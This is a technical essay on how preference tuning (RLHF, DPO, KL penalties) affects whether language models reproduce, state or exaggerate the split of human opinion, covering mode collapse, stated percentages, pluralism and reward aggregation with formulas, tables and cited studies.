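where g is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The reference probability is a factor whatever f is. Other divergences also introduce an error of their own. Bradley–Terry shares require g to be an exponential function, and among the f-divergences only KL has that property. If one reverses the KL divergence, for example, an 80/20 split comes out as 76/24 even with β at 1 and an even reference model.

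### Which part of the objective is to blame

Researchers largely agree on the formula for the optimum, but they disagree about which part of the training objective causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, which they split into two terms:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · (average of log π_ref(y) over answers drawn from π)

The entropy H(π) favors variety, and the other term favors answers that are likely under the reference model. The same β weights both, so a developer who lowers it to let the model move away from its reference also lowers the weight on variety. Xiao and colleagues prove that the optimum matches the choice shares only if the entropy has a weight of exactly 1 and there is no reference term, apart from additions that don't change the optimum. Both groups therefore propose objectives that treat entropy separately.

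*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same identity and concludes that KL penalties prevent mode collapse. The proof shows that the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce. That probability could be one in a million, so the result is compatible with the 80/20 example. The result does weaken the case for blaming the penalty, which is the only part of the objective that keeps the model from becoming certain. Probabilities become too extreme because the penalty's entropy term is too weak at the usual values of β.

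Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximizing average reward. They study a simplified learner that adjusts the probabilities of a fixed list of answers by following the gradient of the average score. Its log odds change at the rate

d/dt log(π(A)/π(B)) = π(A) · a(A) − π(B) · a(B)

where the advantage a of an answer is its score minus the learner's current average. Because each advantage is multiplied by the answer's current probability, frequent answers gain faster. Suppose A and B both score 1 and have probabilities of 40% and 20%, while a third answer scores 0 and has the remaining 40%. The average score is 0.6, both good answers have an advantage of 0.4, and the log odds of A over B grow at a rate of 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08. A pulls ahead although it is no better than B.

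Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable even among equally good answers. If A and B are the only answers and score the same, both advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. If there is also a worse third answer, the probabilities of A and B drift, but the drift slows as the third answer's probability approaches zero.

The equation also describes training without a KL penalty, which is the limiting case of the formula as β goes to zero. Sinha and colleagues argue that a penalty only opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. But in theory a penalty also stops the drift at some point, and the two accounts then differ on what happens to two answers with equal scores. Under the formula they keep their reference odds, whereas under the feedback argument the more frequent one should prevail.

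In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a small grid where two end points carried the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several sampled attempts at the same task, and added an entropy bonus. Taking all 42 paths equally often would lead to the first end point 83% of the time, but the trained policy went there nearly 100% of the time. This suggests that the course of training can concentrate a model further than the optimum requires. If language models behave the same way, an opinion that people can word in many ways would gain probability relative to one with few wordings, regardless of how many people hold it.

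Results on language models are consistent with this. Sinha and colleagues used puzzles with many valid solutions. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared, the fraction of valid solutions the model found rose from 16% to 44% on causal inference and from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes. They kept a KL penalty throughout, so the penalty alone cannot explain the difference.

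Their correction wouldn't produce choice shares, because it is meant to make probabilities proportional to the rewards, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding the same number to both scores leaves the human choices they describe unchanged but changes the corrected probabilities. For example, an 80/20 split in human choices corresponds to scores of 1.39 and 0, which would give probabilities of 100% and 0%. Adding 1 to both scores would give about 70% and 30%, and adding 10 would give about 53% and 47%.

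*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes another cause, the direction in which reinforcement learning measures the model's distance from the target distribution π*. Standard training in effect minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which can be small even when the model concentrates on one peak of the target and misses the others. The forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything that is likely under the target. Lambert likewise calls the reverse direction mode-seeking and the forward direction mode-covering.

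The direction of the divergence matters only when a model cannot match its target, π*, because both divergences are zero when it can. With an 80/20 split, an even reference model and β at 0.1, π* gives the minority's answer a probability of one in a million, so even a model that matches π* exactly would almost never give that answer. On this diagnosis, the problem is the shape of the target, and approximating it better cannot help. Covering the target is more useful for the reasoning problems that *Beyond Mode Collapse* addresses, where several solutions can earn the same reward and the target may have several high peaks.

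Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π) alters the target. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), on models trained with checkable rewards, proves that the new target also concentrates on the best strategy once Δ, the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next, is large compared with β. The probability left for all other strategies is at most β · (1 − π_ref(best))/Δ. For an 80/20 split with an even reference model and β at 0.1, this limit is 3.6%. The exact optimum gives the minority's answer 3.5%, which is far more than the one in a million it gets under the usual penalty but still far below its actual 20% share.

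The additional spread can also be a disadvantage. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the usual direction of the KL penalty worked better than the reverse for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because the reversed penalty kept entropy higher than the task required.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

The extreme percentages describe an optimum that real training seldom reaches. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to stop tuning early. They accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but argue that some must remain because training still moves the model toward a biased target.

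We can use the equation of Sinha and colleagues to estimate roughly how much stopping early could help. For two answers, the log odds grow at the rate 2 · π(A) · π(B) · (r_A − r_B). Suppose every pair starts at 50/50 and training stops when the model gives the majority's answer 80% of the time for a pair on which people split 80/20. At that point, the model gives the majority's answer 61% of the time for a 60/40 pair and 90% of the time for a 95/5 pair. Stopping at the right time would therefore prevent most of the exaggeration. But in a real network all prompts share the same weights, so training on one pair also affects the others, and a developer who doesn't know how people split can't tell when to stop. Stopping early also doesn't correct the probabilities the model starts with. If people are evenly divided on a question and the model starts at 90/10, the two answers have equal scores,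 so the model stays at 90/10.

The exponent also varies between training runs. It equals 1/β only if the differences between the reward model's scores equal the log odds of human choice. If the reward model halves those differences, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.2, and the preferred option in an 80/20 split gets a probability of 99.9% instead of 99.9999%. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective limits how far the probabilities concentrate.

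Some exaggeration may be desirable. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If everyone would prefer A on reflection but 40% of the raters chose B by mistake, a model that produces A 98% of the time is closer to their considered preference than one that produces it 60% of the time. The argument fails where the minority really does prefer B, and single votes aren't enough to distinguish a real preference from a mistake.

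In ranking tests by Chen and colleagues, DPO left most of the reference model's wrong rankings in place, which suggests that actual models can be far from the optimum. For long answers, a tuned model's probabilities may therefore fail to match human choices mainly because they are still close to the reference model's, and less because of the exponent.

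## The case that the model still knows the split and can be asked for it

The third view is that tuning changes which answers a model produces but preserves its information about people, which anyone can retrieve by asking for percentages. Saying that a model "knows" the split means only that these percentages, called its verbalized distribution, are close to the real survey result. The method doesn't require β or the reference model, so it works on any commercial chatbot.

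### From stated confidence to stated opinion

The idea began with questions of fact. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other chatbots of the time for an answer and the probability that it was correct. They compared this stated confidence with the frequency of the model's most common answer in ten samples. On quiz questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.078 for the sampled frequencies and 0.024 for the stated confidence. On science questions, stating a confidence for one guess reduced the error only from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced it to 0.056.

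Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) applied the method to opinion in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. Five models estimated how groups such as Democrats, women or the residents of a country had answered questions about politics, values and books. The researchers obtained each distribution in three ways, from the probabilities of the option letters, from a sequence of 30 answers written by the model, and from written percentages. GPT-4's mean total variation distance from the real answers was 0.550 with letter probabilities, 0.278 with the sequence and 0.229 with percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is closer to the real answers than GPT-4's letter probabilities were.

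Meister and colleagues call the difference between the sequence and the percentages the knowledge-to-simulation gap. The sequence had a larger error than the percentages did, by 21% for GPT-4 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Some of this gap is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

### What tuning does to sampled and stated answers

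If the third view is right, tuning a base model should make its sampled answers worse and leave its stated percentages about as good as before. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues tested this in *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) on three base models and their tuned versions, using 59 questions about economic opinion from a Pew Research Center survey. To get sampled answers, they generated 100 free-text replies per question and had another model sort them into the survey's options. The table shows the mean total variation distance from the human answers across the whole population and six groups within it. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.271.

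| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, tuned | Stated, base | Stated, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Tuning raised the error of sampled answers by half or more in all three pairs, while the error of stated percentages fell in two pairs and barely changed in the third. The tuned models' sampled answers also showed differences between groups at about twice their real size, while the base models' showed them at about 70%. These results fit the third view, although the smallest model had little knowledge to preserve, since its stated percentages were slightly less accurate than giving every answer an equal share, both before and after tuning.

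Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, with less favorable results. They followed an earlier seven-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training stages, and its stated percentages got worse on two surveys and better on a third. Tuning can therefore change the stated percentages too, at least in small models.

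In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) looked for the stage at which sampling gets worse. They specified a distribution in each prompt and asked for one draw from it. For OLMo 2, the mean distance between the draws and the target was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. About two fifths of the increase came before the model was trained on any preference data, so the exponent 1/β can't fully explain concentrated answers.

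GPT-4o failed more completely. When the prompt called for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it produced A in all 200 calls, yet it described the distribution correctly. That description shows little about its knowledge of people, because the prompt already gave the percentages. The same researchers' test on 100 Pew questions is better evidence. They had GPT-4o answer as each of 100 imaginary respondents, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and added up the answers. The totals missed the real distribution by 0.46, while a single request for percentages missed it by 0.22. For 57% of the respondent-question pairs they checked, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. The answers should have varied because, although one real person would repeat an answer, each description fits many people who disagree with one another.

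### Whether stated percentages predict behavior

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how far a model's two distributions diverge. They used the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, and three open models: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. They call the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters its behavior distribution, and the percentages it writes its knowledge distribution. Their alignment score is based on the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. They divide this by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

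With prompts that named the country, the percentages scored 0.843 to 0.875 and the letter probabilities 0.765 to 0.804. This advantage came almost entirely from how the answers were spread across the options. The percentages were hardly better at identifying the most popular human answer. When Liu and colleagues scored only how close each distribution's top answer was to that answer, the percentages got 0.765 to 0.809 and the letter probabilities 0.748 to 0.813. Spread can be measured by entropy, divided here by its maximum so that equal shares give 1. It averaged 0.766 for people and, with prompts that named no country, 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities and 0.83 to 0.87 for the percentages. The models' percentages therefore reflected human disagreement but overstated it.

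The two distributions had different top answers on 37% of the questions. For example, a model's percentages may put "rather important" first for a country, while the same model most often picks "very important" when told to answer as a typical respondent from that country. The percentages are therefore an unreliable guide to even the model's own most likely answer.

To get a single distribution that respects both, Liu and colleagues mix them:

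D = w · D_letters + (1 − w) · D_stated

They choose the weight w by minimizing

TV(D, D_stated) + λ · max(0, D(k) − D(t))

where TV is the total variation distance, t is the answer with the highest letter probability, and k is the strongest of the other answers in the mixture. The second term is a penalty that disappears once t is at least level with k, and λ sets its strength. Suppose the letter probabilities for A and B are 90% and 10%, and the stated percentages are 40% and 60%. Any w above 0.2 puts A in front, and a w of 0.3 gives 55% and 45%. Each model gets one weight per dataset, so some questions end up with more of the letter probabilities than they need and others with too little.

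Across six models and three other opinion datasets, the mixture's top answer matched the model's own 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. The distance from the human answers grew from 28.8% to 33.8%, which Liu and colleagues consider a minor drawback. For someone estimating opinion, however, the error is about a sixth larger with no offsetting benefit, because the mixture is only more consistent with the model's own answers, and the penalty was included to produce that consistency. The mixture's entropy (0.73) was closer to that of people (0.75) than the entropy of the stated percentages (0.85), but entropy doesn't depend on which options receive the probability.

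Prompts do little to bring a model's sampled answers into line with the percentages it states. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin would land heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 68%. Across their test distributions, the best method without training removed only 19% of the error. They then trained the model with a reward that favors an answer when it appears in the other samples less often than the target requires, and penalizes it when it appears too often. This reduced the probability of heads to 4%, still eight times the target. People who only need simulated survey answers can avoid the problem by drawing from the stated percentages with an ordinary random number generator. A related technique asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, with the aim of getting more variety in open-ended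 text.

The advantage of stated percentages also depends on a model's training. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioral science tasks, most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when researchers sampled their answers. Models tuned on records of human behavior tended to be more accurate when sampled, and one of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second for its sampled answers and last for its stated distributions. Among the other models, those that did well on one measure usually did well on the other. An accurate stated distribution is therefore some evidence that a general-purpose model will simulate people better than other models, but it doesn't show how that model will answer a particular question.

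### Why flat distributions score well

Liu and colleagues also warn that a high alignment score can come from a lack of information. With prompts that named no country, the percentages from OLMo-3.1-32B matched Mongolia second best of all 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents happen to spread their answers almost evenly, and so did the model. The scores make more sense next to those of equal shares:

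| Country | OLMo's stated percentages | Equal shares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

Mongolia has nearly the same score as the United States, but its improvement over equal shares is about a quarter as large and much closer to Myanmar's. With the mixed distribution, Mongolia drops from second place to tenth. Subtracting the equal-shares score shows the problem more directly than using the mixed distribution, and it doesn't require letter probabilities. Since the prompt didn't mention Mongolia, the ranking could in any case only show whose answers the model's default percentages resemble, not what the model had learned about Mongolians.

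### Correcting the percentages with survey data

If a model's percentages are wrong in a consistent way, researchers can use real survey results to learn a correction. Kambhatla and colleagues did this for 92 questions from three surveys, one on science and health, one on American public opinion, and one on values around the world. They obtained each model's distribution for a question by sampling the same prompt five times, sampling five paraphrases of it once each, or asking for percentages. They then fitted a regression that takes the share a model gives an option and returns a corrected share, rescaled the corrected shares to sum to 100%, and tested the method on questions not used for fitting. The table shows averages over the five main models and the three surveys, for prompts that named no group. The scores are alignment scores like those of Liu and colleagues, in percent, and the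 error is 100 minus the score.

| Method | Score before correction | Score after correction | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 64.0 | 84.6 | 57% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 64.1 | 84.6 | 57% |
| Stated percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 | 25% |

Correction nearly erased the advantage of asking for percentages. Sampled answers may contain the same knowledge in a distorted form, but much of the gain from correction may come simply from flattening the distributions. On the World Values Survey, nine of the fifteen combinations of model and method scored exactly 80.3 after correction, though their starting scores were between 46.5 and 75.3. These identical scores suggest that the regression may have learned to return the same number for every option regardless of the model's answers, which becomes equal shares after rescaling. That would also explain why one to ten example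 distributions were usually enough to train it.

Other evidence suggests that the letter probabilities retain some information about the split. Meister and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which raises all of a model's probabilities to the same fitted power and rescales them. GPT-4's distance fell from 0.550 to 0.273, well below the 0.363 for giving every answer an equal share, but Llama 3 70B's fell only from 0.495 to 0.469.

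*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's letter probabilities with the percentages it states when asked. A model is worth r respondents if its mean squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. On 961 older survey questions, most of them from the benchmark SimBench, giving every answer an equal share was worth 4.4 respondents. The raw letter probabilities of Qwen3.5-9B were worth 3.9. Fitting a temperature and an adjustment for non-answers such as "don't know" raised that to 7.0. The same model's stated percentages, with the same kind of correction, were worth 6.5. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.84. For this small model, then, asking for percentages yielded no more information than flattening its letter probabilities.

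For the strongest models, putting real survey results in the prompt improves predictions more than using them to correct the model's answers afterwards. On questions from weekly American polls, the percentages stated by Claude Fable 5.2 were as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. Arithmetic corrections raised this to 38 respondents at best, while a prompt that listed the real results for the other half of the same survey's questions raised it to 54. Results from other pollsters in the same week added almost nothing.

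The gains were larger for subgroups. Suppose a model states that 50% of everyone and 62% of young people support a policy, and the real overall figure is 44%. Adding the model's 12-point difference to the real figure gives 56% for young people. Over twenty groups, this correction raised the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's estimates from 27 respondents to 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163. Using the overall result unchanged for every group was worth only 15, so the model's stated differences contained information even where its percentages were wrong. Men and women are an exception, because their views are so close to the average that the overall result alone was worth 179 respondents, compared with 34 for the best model without it.

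Bang and colleagues also tested the kind of judgment that preference tuning relies on. Twelve models estimated how annotators would divide among four candidate responses to each of 130 prompts. Their estimates were as accurate as those obtained by polling 5 to 14 annotators. Most preference datasets keep only one verdict per comparison, so the models' stated percentages could be a better guide to the split than the recorded votes, provided that the population is similar.

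### Groups the model has read little about

In the tests by Bang and colleagues, the prompt named the population, so they measure knowledge of a group better than Mongolia's ranking does. The table shows how many respondents each source was worth:

| Survey | Equal shares | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (United States) | 3.0 | 14 | 38 | 79 |
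| European Social Survey | 7.3 | 17 | 36 | 45 |
| Afrobarometer | 3.5 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| Latinobarómetro | 5.5 | 10 | 17 | 17 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 3.5 | 7 | 12 | 13 |

On a question that divides people 60/40, an estimate as accurate as a survey of 79 respondents is typically off by 5 or 6 percentage points, and one as accurate as a survey of 17 is off by about 12. The percentages a model states are therefore a rough guide to African and Latin American opinion, though still much better than assuming that every answer is equally common. Claude Fable 5.2's squared error was 79% lower than that assumption's on Afrobarometer, compared with 84% lower on the European survey and 96% lower on the American questions.

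Some of this performance may come from memorizing published results. The same model was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a much-cited American survey, which Bang and colleagues take as a possible sign of memorization. To rule this out, they collected 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. On those questions, the sixteen models were worth 7 to 49 respondents. All of the polls came from the United States, Canada, Australia and Western Europe, so this test doesn't show how well the models would do on new questions in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

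Asking a second model is a poor way to check the first where no survey exists. When the best model's estimate of a share was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. On the older questions, combining all sixteen models was as accurate as surveying 25 respondents, compared with 23 for the best model alone.

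## The case that a model should not match the split in opinion

The three views so far concern what one can learn about people from a tuned model. A fourth view holds that an assistant should always give the best answer available, and should not give a different answer in 30% of conversations just because 30% of people would choose it.

Sampling in proportion to opinion also satisfies fewer people than always giving the most popular answer, for the same reason that it earns fewer points from a grader who rewards only right answers. If 70% of people want answer A, 30% want B, and the model can't tell who is asking, always giving A satisfies 70% of them, while sampling satisfies only 58% on average. One can still defend sampling as fairer, since otherwise the minority never gets its answer.

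Popularity is a poor guide on questions of fact, and raters sometimes reward mistakes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant built at Anthropic. The researchers told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. The reward models trained on these choices gave a much higher score to a detailed but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections than to an honest "I don't know". The researchers had written both answers, so the example may be unlike the training data. *RLHS* (2025) argues more generally that immediate approval can reward inaccurate answers, because people judge an answer before they see its consequences.

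Some minority answers are also harmful. If 5% of a population would answer a question with a call for violence, a model that matched the population would give that answer to one user in twenty.

Finally, some disagreement is error that a majority vote removes. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If each labeler had independently had a 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every comparison, voting would have raised agreement by nine points instead of five. The gain may have been smaller because some comparisons were close calls, or because the labelers shared tastes that the researchers didn't.

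### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue for matching the split. They call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a stated population is. This is distributional alignment, although they describe it as calibration.

Supporters of matching the split argue that training on average preferences treats differences between people as noise when they are information. Many societies also value the coexistence of competing perspectives for its own sake. And when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm, its outcomes become less fair. The last argument supports variety, but doesn't require it to match the proportions of opinion.

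Matching the split in opinion is clearly desirable when someone uses a model to simulate a population, for example to try out a survey before sending it to real people. Even then, asking the model for percentages may work better than sampling its answers. For a general assistant, Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which population it should match, that many open-ended questions have no survey data, and that randomness is unwelcome in settings such as customer support. They suggest limiting harmful answers by first restricting the model to reasonable ones.

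They also define two other kinds of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization to a single user as a form of steering.

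| Kind of pluralism | Replies to a question that divides people 70/30 | What the generation probabilities reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | A in 70% of replies, B in 30% | The split |
| Overton | Both A and B in every reply | Nothing about the split |
| Steerable | A or B, depending on the perspective requested | The view of that person or group |

The fourth view is compatible with both alternatives. If a model gave each user the answer they prefer, everyone would be satisfied, and its replies across all users would still split 70/30. But the model would have to know each user's preference, and guessing it from a broad category such as nationality risks stereotyping.

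A model can present several views without knowing the user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this, whereas earlier work combined the outputs of several models. The danger is false balance, where an opinion held by 5% of people is presented as equal to one held by 95%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting how much support each answer has, which would require accurate percentages.

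### What a single reward does with a divided population

Anyone who wants the model to give the best answer still has to define "best" for cases where people disagree. In RLHF, the reward model's training loss does this implicitly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the effect of hidden context, which is anything that influences a comparison but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

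The reason is that at the minimum of the training loss, if all pairs are equally common in the data, every answer a satisfies

Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the alternatives b. The reward model thus predicts each answer's average win rate correctly, even when no set of scores can reproduce every pair. An answer with a higher average win rate needs a higher score.

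For example, suppose that 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority puts A first. The fitted scores imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. With an even reference model and β at 0.1, the optimal tuned model gives B 99.5% of the time. The formula for recovering choice shares would also return 63%, because it can only recover what the reward contains. Including C, which nobody ranks first, reverses the order of A and B. Without C in the data, A would have come out ahead by 55 to 45.

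B may still be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. Which answer satisfies people more on average depends on how strongly they feel, but comparisons record only which answer each person chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The information would slightly annoy the majority and greatly help the minority, but the reward model learns only that most users prefer answers without it.

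They prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons of this kind. The Borda ranking agrees with it when people's deviations from the average are random and have the same distribution for every answer, but the two rankings can differ when a group feels strongly about particular answers. They also caution that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

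*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that DPO's implicit reward also follows the Borda count. In its example, a third of users strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones, and a third slightly favor medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. The effect is small, however, because medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three lengths equally often, the tuned model would write medium summaries 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. A model tuned on average utility would write medium ones about 2% of the time.

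Their results also depend on which answers people compare. They ranked the possible answers to a Pew survey question about considering an electric car. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it was the second or third choice of each of three political groups. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons put a different answer first. They had to infer the strength of preferences from the survey shares, so the example is more useful for showing how the problem arises than for estimating how much harm it does.

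### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average utility a model can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the model achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2.5 means that users might get as little as 40% of the achievable utility. They assume that each person assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(b · (u(x) − u(y))). Here b, which is unrelated to the KL strength β, measures how consistently people choose what they value more. When b is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

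If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

which is about 2.5 when b is 5. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer highly and everyone else slightly prefers the others. They choose the group sizes so that every comparison splits 50/50. The minority's answer has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the data give no hint of which answer it is.

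Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this bound, or 6.4 when b is 5. With a constraint, it can grow exponentially in b. The proof uses three answers, including a popular one that appears in nearly all comparisons but that the reference model almost never produces. The reward model mostly learns how the other two compare with the popular one, and it can rank those two in the wrong order. Yet they are the only answers the tuned model can produce often without moving too far from the reference model.

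An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible bound. It looks for a distribution over answers that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other distribution the constraint allows. Without a constraint, it would always choose A in the example with 55% and 45%.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF. They analyze a version with reward clipping, which limits the size of the scores, and trace the loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the reference model produces. In one representative setting, distortion grows roughly in proportion to b · B, where B is an upper limit on the log of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sources. If the frequencies match, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of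 the best possible. They conclude that RLHF doesn't usually break down merely because users differ.

This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their own reference model's answers. Most of the comparison data for InstructGPT came from its supervised models, according to Ouyang and colleagues. It is less reassuring for developers who use other models' answers, because two models can assign very different probabilities to a long text, which makes B large.

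Neither result supports matching the split in opinion. Both judge a model by average utility, and ignoring the constraint on drift, a model maximizes this by always giving the answer with the highest average utility. The average can also be high even when one group does badly, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines the question group by group.

### Whether disagreement is signal or noise

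The fourth view is most persuasive when disagreement is error and least persuasive when people have lasting, opposed preferences. We can't distinguish these cases by how often raters agree with one another. If 70% of raters always choose A and 30% always choose B, two randomly chosen raters agree 58% of the time. If every rater chooses A 70% of the time, two raters also agree 58% of the time. We can distinguish the cases by having the same person judge twice, because raters with fixed opinions always repeat their choice, while wavering raters repeat it only 58% of the time. In general, raters' agreement with themselves exceeds their agreement with one another by twice the variance across raters in the probability of choosing A.

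Most studies report only agreement between people. The table includes two benchmarks, *HREF* (2024), which covers instruction following, and *RMB* (2024), which tests reward models.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who supplied the training data, with one another | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labelers who supplied none of it, with one another | 77.3% |
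| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with one another | 72% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *HREF* | Annotators with one another | 67.0% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Annotators with one another | 70% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Annotators with one another | 86% |

The 63% is the rate of agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative. Later work sometimes misreports it. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues for high "intra-annotator disagreement", which would mean that raters contradicted themselves. Slocum and colleagues report 37% disagreement among raters, which may come from the same figure.

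The same comparisons suggest that some of the disagreement was error. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained only on the crowdworkers' judgments. Training on many raters' judgments seems to have averaged out some individual mistakes, as the majority vote did for summaries.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, come to a different conclusion after reading the pairs on which people disagreed. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers identified ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair. These were the most common across the two datasets:

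| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, and that reward models should represent it. But a plausible reason for disagreeing doesn't show that the annotators would stand by their choices. When one response is seven times as long as the other, length will look like the cause even if an annotator chose carelessly. Disagreement is most likely to last on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, which made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

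Most of these causes are also weak reasons for proportional sampling. If people disagree about length, a model serves them better by adapting to each user than by varying response length at random. If the request is ambiguous, the model can ask what the user meant.

Studies in which the same person judges twice are rarer and smaller. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat their judgments after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and their slight preferences were less stable than their strong ones. A person who takes their usual side four times in five would choose the same side twice 68% of the time. Two such people with the same usual side would also agree with each other 68% of the time. That is close to several of the rates in the first table, so wavering alone could produce much of the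 disagreement there. But the sample is tiny, and the participants could also answer "about the same", which gave them another way to change their answer.

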